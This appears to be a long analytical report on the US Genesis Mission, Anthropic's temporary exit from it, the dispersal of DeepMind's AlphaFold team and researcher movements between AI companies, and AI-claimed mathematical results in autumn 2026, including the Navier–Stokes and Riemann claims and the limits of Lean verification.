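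Credits cost a company less than their list price, and some may not be new. OpenAI had already counted its work for the mission in its commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

The companies hope to get several things in return, most obviously later sales. *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes an industry executive who said that companies were contributing first and expected that "the revenue will flow". As with OpenAI's free accounts for academics, scientists who start on donated credits may pay for the models later.

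Federal data could matter more than sales. The government holds measurements that appear nowhere on the internet, and frontier developers are running short of new text. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes the mission in its subtitle as sharing US data and resources with top AI companies. But the order requires strict vetting of outsiders and leaves the terms to later agreements on data use, model sharing and ownership. It neither allows nor forbids companies to train their general-purpose models on the data. Those agreements would show whether the mission gives frontier developers data they could not buy.

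Companies also learn from the scientists. Anthropic offered the laboratories Claude and a team of engineers, and said it would use what it learned to develop its tools. Google gave all 17 laboratories early access to Co-Scientist. Improvements made for physicists could end up in the models the public uses.

When the department announced its supercomputer partnership with AMD, an official told Reuters that the government would host the machines, the companies would supply them and pay the capital costs, and both would share the computing power. This arrangement comes closest to direct public support for private AI computing, but it began before the Genesis Mission, and the partners were chipmakers, a computer manufacturer and a cloud company, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

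### How Anthropic left and came back

Anthropic was one of the 24 organisations that signed in December. By March 2026 its name no longer appeared on the Genesis Mission's website, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. A list of 66 partners published on the Department of Energy's site in June includes all of the original 24 except Anthropic.

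The reason was almost certainly a dispute over Anthropic's refusal in February to lift restrictions that prevent the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded with a post, quoted by Built In, ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology. On 5 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which could force other government contractors to stop using Claude (Fortune, 2026). The Energy Department said it was reviewing its Anthropic contracts on the President's instructions, but neither it nor the company told FedScoop why the name had disappeared.

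Relations later improved, though the dispute continued. Anthropic regained its federal contractor status on 12 June, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 8 October the company made its $150 million pledge to the mission, and on 27 October it announced a 40 per cent discount for government customers, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

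Anthropic was therefore outside the mission for about seven months. In that time it launched Claude Science and kept competing with OpenAI and Google at the frontier. Poulson put its valuation at $1.2 trillion in July. CoinGape, citing the company's disclosures for its planned stock market listing, reports that federal contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Membership of the mission cannot have mattered much to its competitive position. The ban was a bigger threat, since Anthropic could have lost customers among military contractors.

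During the ban, the White House still listed Anthropic's $50 billion data centre project among the investments it claimed credit for, as FedScoop reported in *Trump administration is still touting a $50B Anthropic investment amid agency ban*. The project was worth about ten times the total federal commitments to the Genesis Mission.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments describe their programmes differently, and spend less where the amounts are public:

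| Programme | Start | Money announced | First aims | Reasons the government stresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI for Science programme | March 2023, extended by a national AI policy in August 2025 | No overall figure | Basic sciences, drugs, crop breeding and new materials | Productivity and economic growth |
| European Union's RAISE | November 2025 | €107 million for the pilot, about $125 million | Pooling data, computing and researchers | Competitiveness, and keeping researchers in Europe |
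| United Kingdom's AI for Science Strategy | 20 November 2025 | Up to £137 million, about $180 million | Drug discovery first, with fusion, materials and quantum research also among its priorities | Health, growth and keeping a strong position in science |
| United States' Genesis Mission | 24 November 2025 | Over $320 million in the first round | Energy, discovery science and national security | Winning the AI race, energy and security |

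RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) supports both scientists who use AI and research on AI itself, including advanced general models. Its support for AI research makes it the European programme closest to competing at the AI frontier. The European Commission also plans to spend €600 million on computing time for researchers and start-ups. Still, the whole RAISE pilot costs about as much as a modest AI start-up raises from investors.

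The first goal of the British government's strategy is to shorten the search for new drugs. The government also relies on a frontier developer. Three weeks after publishing the strategy, it announced a partnership in which Google DeepMind would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain and give British scientists priority access to tools such as Co-Scientist. Google had therefore offered similar tools to two governments within about ten days.

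China's Ministry of Science and Technology launched its programme with the country's main funder of basic research. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, put science first among the six areas of its "AI Plus" policy. It asked for large scientific models and shared datasets, much as Trump did three months later. The sixth area was international cooperation. Chinese leaders did not present their science programme mainly in terms of national competition, although they see AI as a contest with the United States and openly stated in their 2017 national plan that they wanted to lead the world.

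Trump is the only leader of the four governments to have used a race as the opening argument for a science programme. The difference in language reflects the audience more than the size of the race. American officials need money from Congress, and competition with a rival has often persuaded it to fund science, most famously after Sputnik.

### Whether one programme prompted another

The other three governments cannot have been reacting to the Genesis Mission, because they all started first. The British strategy came out only four days before Trump's order, but governments prepare such documents for months. RAISE began as a proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, in July 2024 for a European AI research council modelled on CERN.

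Trump could have been responding to them, but the Energy Department had wanted a programme of this kind for years. In 2024, under President Biden, it proposed a similar one called FASST, but Congress did not pass a Senate bill that would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for it. China was already part of the argument. The Genesis Mission looks like an old departmental plan that a president was finally willing to sign, at a time when AI had become much more prominent.

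Since the order, the best documented foreign response has been to join in. In June 2026 Coe pointed to a recently announced five-year partnership with Japan worth $1 billion, and in October the United States led a coalition of countries in endorsing a shared "Kyoto Vision" for science. China may still respond competitively, though its response may take longer to appear and may not be public. Trump has created something close to the science partnership Anthony Aguirre recommended, but has compared it to the Manhattan Project, the model Aguirre feared China would copy.

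### Whether the money pays for general-purpose models

Most of the money pays for scientific work. Of the $320 million in the first round, $30 million went to a consortium led by Argonne that builds AI models for science and engineering, and $40 million went to a shared system for hosting models and data, according to the American Institute of Physics. Although the department describes the consortium's models as "self-improving", which sounds like a frontier developer's ambition, $30 million would cover only 3 per cent of a $1 billion training run, and the consortium has to serve several fields.

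The projects from October are even more specialised. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a fusion machine, a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and AI tools for designing enzymes. The National Science Foundation is spending $100 million on datasets intended to work like the Protein Data Bank, the archive from which AlphaFold learned. This is probably AlphaFold's clearest influence on any government programme, and it leads to more narrow models.

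Some of the work indirectly helps the AI race. The challenges include designing better chips, partly for AI, and improving the electricity grid, on which data centres depend. Researchers can also use frontier models through the platform, and the government may one day pay for that use. If Congress passed the Senate's $467.8 million, laboratories would spend most of it on salaries, instruments and computers. Even if they spent all of it on OpenAI's models, it would equal only about 2 per cent of the $25 billion a year the company was earning in early 2026.

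Private spending is far larger, so ending the public programmes would not force any frontier developer to train a smaller model. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend up to $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. The department's three rounds of awards total about $729 million. At their planned rate, the four companies would spend that much in less than nine hours, and as much as the $5 billion of federal commitments in two and a half days.

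### Whether the programmes give the race political licence

A cheap programme could still matter if it made voters and politicians more willing to accept the race. Gil has come close to describing this as his aim. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports his remarks at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in February 2026. He acknowledged that many people in AI worry about rapid scaling, predicted that demonstrations in fusion or quantum computing would win over the critics, and said that America had to move quickly to compete with China.

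The White House makes a similar connection in its fact sheet, which gives models of protein structures as an example of what AI can do for research and then presents the mission as a way to "win and stay ahead in the AI race". AlphaFold did not help train a general-purpose model, but its success could be used in this way to justify one. A reader who does not know the difference between the two kinds of model would take them for a single technology that cures diseases and that America must lead.

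The department has since made the difference harder to see. In July it described its projects as using "AI", but by October it was calling the same kind of work "Super Intelligence", or "SI". It now describes the RNA database as training data for "SI models", although the project's own title still uses "AI". If the department credits a new enzyme to superintelligence, people may conclude that the race to build superintelligence is already producing results.

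These examples show what officials want people to believe, but they are weaker evidence that the belief has changed anyone's decisions. Trump had launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025 and ordered faster permits for data centres in July, four months before the mission. Jobs, security and competition with China had been reason enough for him to do both. TNW's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* likewise groups the mission with export financing for American-built AI infrastructure, which the government had supported for commercial reasons.

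Gil has objected to how much attention AI gets in accounts of his programme. He told FedScoop (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026) that the mission is "AI for something", meaning science and engineering, and that physicists need not treat AI as the most important thing in the world. He may hold both views sincerely, since he has to win over laboratory scientists who resent the hype and politicians who respond to it.

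Congress is the only audience whose reaction has been measured. After hearing about the race, the Manhattan Project and the 5,000 proposals, both chambers refused the $1.2 billion the White House requested for the department's AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft would provide about two-fifths of that amount, but for a different set of offices. In late November the department was still working under the previous year's budget, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December.

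## 2026: the end of the AlphaFold team and the movement of researchers

In the first half of 2026, while American officials were recruiting scientists for the Genesis Mission, John Jumper moved from science to software. According to The Decoder, he and Jonas Adler, who had also worked on AlphaFold, joined Code Strike, an internal Google group working to make the company's models better at writing code. Jumper had won a share of the Nobel Prize less than two years earlier.

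Google badly needed help with coding. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google began to fall behind in the summer of 2025, when it concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot while rivals got better at coding. Businesses were soon paying large sums for coding tools, and Claude Code brought in much of Anthropic's new revenue. Competition over general-purpose models therefore gave Google a reason to put Jumper, its best-known protein researcher, on a different problem. This is consistent with the argument that the race draws talent away from science. It is not public whether Jumper asked for the move or Google asked him.

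On 19 June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years and would take some time off first. In his post, which Mint quotes, he thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on him but gave no reason for leaving. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, a third AlphaFold author, also chose Anthropic. The same week, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, less than two years after Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from a start-up.

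Jumper's reasons were still unclear when Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind* covered the move. Other employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were making large offers, they were tired of being behind, and some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Any or none of these reasons could apply to Jumper.

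Neither Jumper nor Anthropic has said what he will do there, but The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* connects the hire with Anthropic's growing interest in biology. Working on biology would return him to science, though at a company whose main business is a general-purpose model, while working on coding would make this a move between competitors in the AI race.

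Anthropic now has a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco area, according to a September Reuters report carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, confirmed this and said real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for some time. One person familiar with the plans said Anthropic wanted Claude to direct robots that carry out experiments with little human help. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery and would not say what it was for.

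### Where the other authors went

The Financial Times reported in late July that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026), the newspaper tracked the career moves of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold papers, drawing partly on people who knew about the moves. Most of the researchers had changed projects within the company over the previous year. Nearly a quarter of those who had been full-time DeepMind employees had left the company.

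DeepMind confirmed the transfers. Some researchers went to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Others joined Isomorphic Labs, whose first compound American regulators cleared for human trials in January, according to Exame. Most of these destinations are scientific, and the Gemini projects may be too, since DeepMind builds tools for scientists on Gemini. Neither DeepMind nor the Financial Times has reported how many people went to each, so the number who left science can't be calculated.

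"Nearly a quarter" sounds like an exodus, but it is probably a low figure for the industry. The 2021 paper had 33 DeepMind authors, and a quarter of them would be about eight people. For comparison, Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, in which 78 per cent of DeepMind's recent recruits stayed for two years. If a group lost people at that rate for the five years from the paper to the Financial Times report, the share remaining would be

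0.78^2.5 ≈ 0.54

and 46 per cent would have left. The comparison is rough, because new recruits leave more often than established researchers, and some of the authors the newspaper counted may have joined later. Still, AlphaFold's authors seem to have been fairly loyal to DeepMind, at least until their leader left.

DeepMind also replied that many of the moves were more than a year old. Moves made before August 2025 cannot have been a response to the missed deadlines and lost researchers of 2026. They came after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, when the team had less left to do. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* dates the break-up to less than a year after the Nobel Prize. The news came 21 months after the prize, but by DeepMind's account many of the moves may well have happened within the first year.

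Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told the Financial Times that its strategy for nine years had been to set each project a "grand challenge" with a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems such as Co-Scientist, so even a researcher who stays in biology may have a reason to want a better Gemini. This could affect frontier competition more than the transfers do. DeepMind released two specialised models, AlphaGenome 2 and CellGemma, after the team's end became public, so The Decoder goes too far in describing the old approach as abandoned.

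### The case that the work was finished

Two experts in the field who don't work for Google saw nothing alarming in the break-up. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP competition, told Scientific American that DeepMind had done what it set out to do, and asked "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks of Harvard said she would have done exactly the same.

Moult also doubted that the decision would slow anyone down, because independent groups have built their own versions and extensions of AlphaFold 3. The database and prediction server are still running, and closing them too would have given many more biologists reason to complain.

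When Moult said AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem, he meant predicting single structures. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, or form part of larger molecular machines, and researchers still struggle to predict how molecules will bind to them. DeepMind could have kept a team on these problems, which matter a great deal for drugs. But progress on them is harder to measure than it was in CASP, and there is less data to learn from. AlphaFold's success may therefore have made the next protein problem less attractive, as in Corchón's model.

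The end of the AlphaFold project explains why the team dispersed, but not why Jumper, its leader, went on to improve coding tools when he could have moved to enzymes or fusion, as his colleagues did. The evidence suggests that the project's end and Google's difficulties in 2026 both contributed, to different degrees for different people. Most of the team had finished their work and moved on, many to other science, while Google's difficulties probably account for where Jumper and Adler went.

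### The August reshuffle

On 5 August Sundar Pichai told staff that Demis Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his job at Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Alphabet's shares closed 4 per cent lower on the news, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

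The 2023 merger had put Hassabis in charge of both Gemini and DeepMind's science. Pichai now put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini and left Hassabis to work on long-term strategy and science. In a message Google published, Pichai wrote that the company had to "stay focused on the AI frontier" and also shape "the future of AGI and science", and that the changes would let it do both. Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo that his main concern was the plan for Gemini and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

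Hassabis described this as a move towards science. He wrote that he would be "leaning into" his work at Isomorphic and that the best way for AI to prove its value was to help cure diseases like cancer. To do so, he gave up day-to-day control of most of DeepMind's people and computers. Several DeepMind engineers told Nolan they saw the change as a loss of independence and a shift of power from London to California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

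The change may also have been smaller than it looked. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that it "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's message supports this view. He wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while". AlphaFold's fame may have helped Hassabis get the top job in 2023, but if Peers is right, he had stopped steering Gemini well before he gave up the title.

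Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day after 27 years. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, as a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit) that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Prominent Google researchers Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le are joining him. Dean told the New York Times that a private company could make choices that were not purely in its financial interest.

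Discovery Loop is only partly a science company. It lists machine learning first among its aims, and a system that automated machine-learning research would help developers of general-purpose models at least as much as chemists, so Dean may still be competing at the AI frontier after leaving Google. Alphabet is a founding investor and will sell the company computing power, and Pichai said the two companies would work together on software for machine learning.

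Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu had discussed Gemini's origins together earlier in the year. By the end of the first week of August, only Kavukcuoglu still worked at Google. The general-purpose side of DeepMind was losing leaders while AlphaFold's authors were leaving, so it is hard to argue that Google's scientists had a special reason to go.

### Researchers who left for science companies

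Investors' money has also allowed researchers to move from frontier developers to science companies. Liam Fedus, who had led the later stages of model training at OpenAI, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at DeepMind. That September, The New York Times reported that more than 20 researchers had left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI projects to join them. Kevin Weil left OpenAI in April 2026 and founded Warp Sciences, and Miles Wang left to start a drug discovery company.

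Whether such a move weakens the race depends on what the person was doing before. Cubuk already worked on materials, so his departure took little or nothing away from Gemini. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) notes that Weil had run products at Instagram and Twitter, and that he led OpenAI's science group by the time he left. Fedus is the best example of a frontier developer losing an important person to science.

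| Researcher | Previous work | New work | Likely effect on general-purpose development |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper and Jonas Adler | AlphaFold, then coding at Google | Anthropic, Jumper's role undisclosed | Gained two people when they joined Code Strike |
| Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | Anthropic | Probably gained one |
| Liam Fedus | Model training at OpenAI | Periodic Labs | Lost one |
| Miles Wang | Research at OpenAI | Drug discovery start-up | Probably lost one |
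| Ekin Dogus Cubuk | Materials research at DeepMind | Periodic Labs | Little or none |
| Kevin Weil | OpenAI's science group | Warp Sciences | Little |
| Jeff Dean and three colleagues | Mostly AI models and computing systems at Google | Discovery Loop | Google lost four, but some of their work may still speed up AI research |
| David Silver | Reinforcement learning at DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence, his own company | Remains in the race, but not through language models |

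Silver belongs in the table because he was an AlphaFold 2 author who left DeepMind, but he did not switch from AI for science to frontier AI. Mint describes his company as an attempt to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning, which he had used for Go.

Three AlphaFold authors are known to have joined Anthropic, while Periodic Labs alone attracted more than 20 people, mostly from large AI companies. These moves favour science in absolute numbers but not in proportion. Three people are about 9 per cent of the 2021 paper's 33 DeepMind authors, while 20 would be only 0.4 per cent of the 5,300 people Anthropic alone employed in September 2026. Losing a few leading researchers is therefore much more noticeable in a scientific team than in a frontier developer.

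Departures from OpenAI also went well beyond science. Fortune (2026) lists the leaders of OpenAI's video application, technology for business customers, enterprise sales and safety work among those who left between April and July. With so many others leaving, Weil's exit is better evidence about OpenAI as a whole than of trouble for science.

### What the hiring and pay figures show

Company-wide figures give a better idea of what is normal. Zeki Data, which analyses the careers of technical staff, compares how many research and advanced-engineering staff each company hires with how many leave. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 Meta hired 3 people for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

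The ratio partly measures growth. If two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, but one hires 2,200 people and the other 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their researchers are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so its ratio was bound to be high. DeepMind's starting figure may be too high because Google merged its laboratories in that same quarter of 2023, and people who had worked at Google Brain could have been counted as new arrivals.

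The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that engineers were leaving DeepMind for Anthropic at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire had published almost the same figure a year earlier, so it probably describes the period before the AlphaFold authors left. SignalFire's ratio for OpenAI was 8 to 1, although OpenAI had no famous science team. Engineers in general were already moving to Anthropic when Jumper, Adler and Pritzel joined.

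Pay helps to explain it. By Anthropic's own filing, its employees and former employees held stock options worth about $98 billion in June 2026, most of it probably with people who had joined early. Newer staff usually receive shares that they earn over several years. Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of these to account for as an expense, which is about

$23.7 billion ÷ 5,300 ≈ $4.5 million

for each employee, if it had divided them equally, which it certainly did not. Jumper's quarter of the Nobel Prize was worth about a quarter of a million dollars. Google answered rival offers with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, according to Nolan's interviews, but it could not offer shares in a company about to go public.

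Biologists can now get similar sums. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for more than $40 million per employee, although the start-up's investors would have taken part of that. Most of the employees were computational biologists who used to work at the drug company Genentech. No university can match such an offer, so the race may draw scientists from universities as well as from Google's science teams.

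### Whether AlphaFold brought researchers in

Jumper's career fits the talent channel unusually well. He joined DeepMind in 2017 after a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, and Hassabis made him head of the AlphaFold team six months after he finished the degree. In 2026 he was working on coding tools for a general-purpose model. Without a protein project, DeepMind would have had much less reason to hire a theoretical chemist, and he might never have joined the AI race. AlphaFold was not yet famous, however, so the project itself attracted him rather than its reputation.

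Pritzel's career does not fit this pattern. He was at DeepMind in 2015, when he co-wrote a well-known paper on reinforcement learning, a year before Hassabis decided to work on proteins. He left general AI research for some years to work on AlphaFold, and may have returned to it by joining Anthropic.

There is little sign in the hiring data that the Nobel Prize helped DeepMind recruit. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* cites Zeki's estimate that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. The prize came between the two periods. DeepMind did not necessarily hire fewer people, since its number of hires would have stayed the same if all the companies together had hired about 2.6 times as many people in the later period. OpenAI and Anthropic were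 also expanding quickly in Europe, where DeepMind had once had few rivals, and its share might have fallen further without the prize.

Lists of previous employers don't support the claim either. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, found that DeepMind's recruits came mostly from elsewhere in Google, followed by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Windsurf, a coding start-up whose leaders Google hired in 2025. These are places to recruit software engineers. The ranking would probably miss a chemist from a small university group, because it ranks employers by how many recruits came from each.

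AlphaFold's fame might also have kept people at DeepMind. In SignalFire's 2025 figures, DeepMind's retention rate was 78 per cent and OpenAI's was 67 per cent. Anthropic, however, retained 80 per cent without a comparable scientific achievement. Its researchers may have stayed because of their shares, the company's attitude to safety or its success.

Google lost part of AlphaFold's prestige when Jumper left. The Next Web wrote that his arrival would lend Anthropic's plans in biology "considerable scientific credibility". Google paid for AlphaFold and for years of free predictions, and a competitor can now introduce one of the project's Nobel laureates to drug companies. An executive deciding whether to fund a similar project might reasonably conclude that part of the reputation it earns will go with the researchers if they leave.

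### How much a few famous cases can prove

Journalists report on researchers their readers have heard of, so a Nobel laureate who joins a rival is more likely to make the news than a colleague who moves to enzyme design. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of AlphaFold's authors, and a worse one of scientists in AI companies. They show that the AI race can take a leading scientist away from science, as it did at least twice at Google in 2026, but not how often this happens.

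A few people can still have a disproportionate effect if they are hard to replace. Fortune notes that leading researchers affect how quickly a laboratory improves its models and how easily it attracts other researchers. Yet Google did not visibly recover during Jumper's months at Code Strike, and it still missed its deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. He may have been too new to the problem, or there too briefly, to make a difference.

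A fairer test would follow everyone who wrote the AlphaFold papers and compare them with DeepMind researchers who published on language models or games in the same years. If the AlphaFold researchers moved to general-purpose work faster than their colleagues left it, competition at the frontier would have drawn people away from science. If both groups changed jobs at about the same rate, the departures of 2026 would mostly reflect the company having fallen behind. Google has the records to make this comparison, and firms such as Zeki Data and SignalFire could attempt it from public career histories.

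## Autumn 2026: discoveries claimed for general-purpose models

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were announcing scientific discoveries within weeks of each other, most of them in mathematics. The rivalry had begun over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In July 2024 DeepMind tried two narrow systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later a version of DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI language model each scored 35, enough for gold.

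OpenAI published its olympiad score on 19 July 2025, using marks from three former medallists it had chosen. DeepMind waited two more days for marks from the olympiad's coordinators, and Hassabis publicly pointed out that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait.

That October, Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online list of Erdős's problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Hassabis replied "this is embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it is a much smaller achievement than proving something new.

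Later claims held up better. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, and the model solved two. Epoch AI isn't wholly independent of OpenAI, which paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. But it reported the 66 failures, and companies seldom publish the number of failures when they announce a discovery. A larger budget might have produced more solutions.

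### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's most famous claim, made on 8 September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water cannot do that, so the equations would no longer describe it in such a case. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

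OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a smooth outside force pushing a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its core spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite. The official wording of the problem allows an outside force, so this counts as an answer.

On 1 September OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company did not expect the model to solve any. Nearly 100 agents, or copies of the model working together, first settled an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier-Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and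 passed useful ideas between groups. Eventually about 10,000 agents were working at once, and they had a proof 88 hours after the start.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method's central idea to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked an infinite series of well-behaved flows to produce one that breaks down. Their version needed an outside force too irregular to qualify for the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

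The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

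OpenAI published its proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement in Lean, followed by the steps that prove it. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a short list of accepted axioms, and rejects the file if any step fails. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", so reviewers search for that word and for extra axioms. If the file passes and contains neither, the theorem is almost certainly true, since only a bug in the checking software could have let a mistake through.

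Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. If an author defined the Riemann zeta function wrongly, for example, Lean could accept a valid proof about a different function.

A Lean file that passes is also no evidence that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level problem. They wrote a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate their argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean file passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

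They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires a function to have four extra derivatives (a measure of its smoothness), while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different estimate by a different argument. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but they want experts to review it like any other. Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

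Lean suits a company that wants to move quickly, because a computer can check in hours a proof that referees might take years to read. It has also changed what mathematicians are willing to announce. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on the theory of computing, noted that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician working on the same equations, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

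### The other claims

The table lists the main claims of the season and where each stood in late November 2026.

| Date | Claimed by | Claim | Who has checked it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | A fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed | Lean, with outside experts comparing the code and the paper | Clay Institute's review pending |
| 23 September | Anthropic | A new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria | Anthropic's own biologists | Function unknown, priority in dispute |
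| 6 October | OpenAI | 722 mathematics manuscripts | Lean, for many of them | The others may contain errors |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Proof of the Kakeya conjecture and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Experts have the model's output | Experts still working out what the results mean |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Yang–Mills theory rests on sound mathematics | Lean and five outside physicists | Physicists satisfied, written proof withheld |
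| 15 November | OpenAI, with a physicist | A way to define the Standard Model on a grid | Physicists have yet to settle it | OpenAI calls it a candidate |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library | Certified, but with no readable proof |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | A fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force | Nobody outside the team | Some numerical data still missing |

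The 722 manuscripts released in October came from the same unreleased OpenAI model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them and reports that mathematicians call the release "The Drop". The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Mathematicians can't read 722 papers quickly, so most of the papers will depend on Lean for verification for some time.

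Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages. Five physicists examined it for the company. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof covers only the first half of the Millennium problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory.

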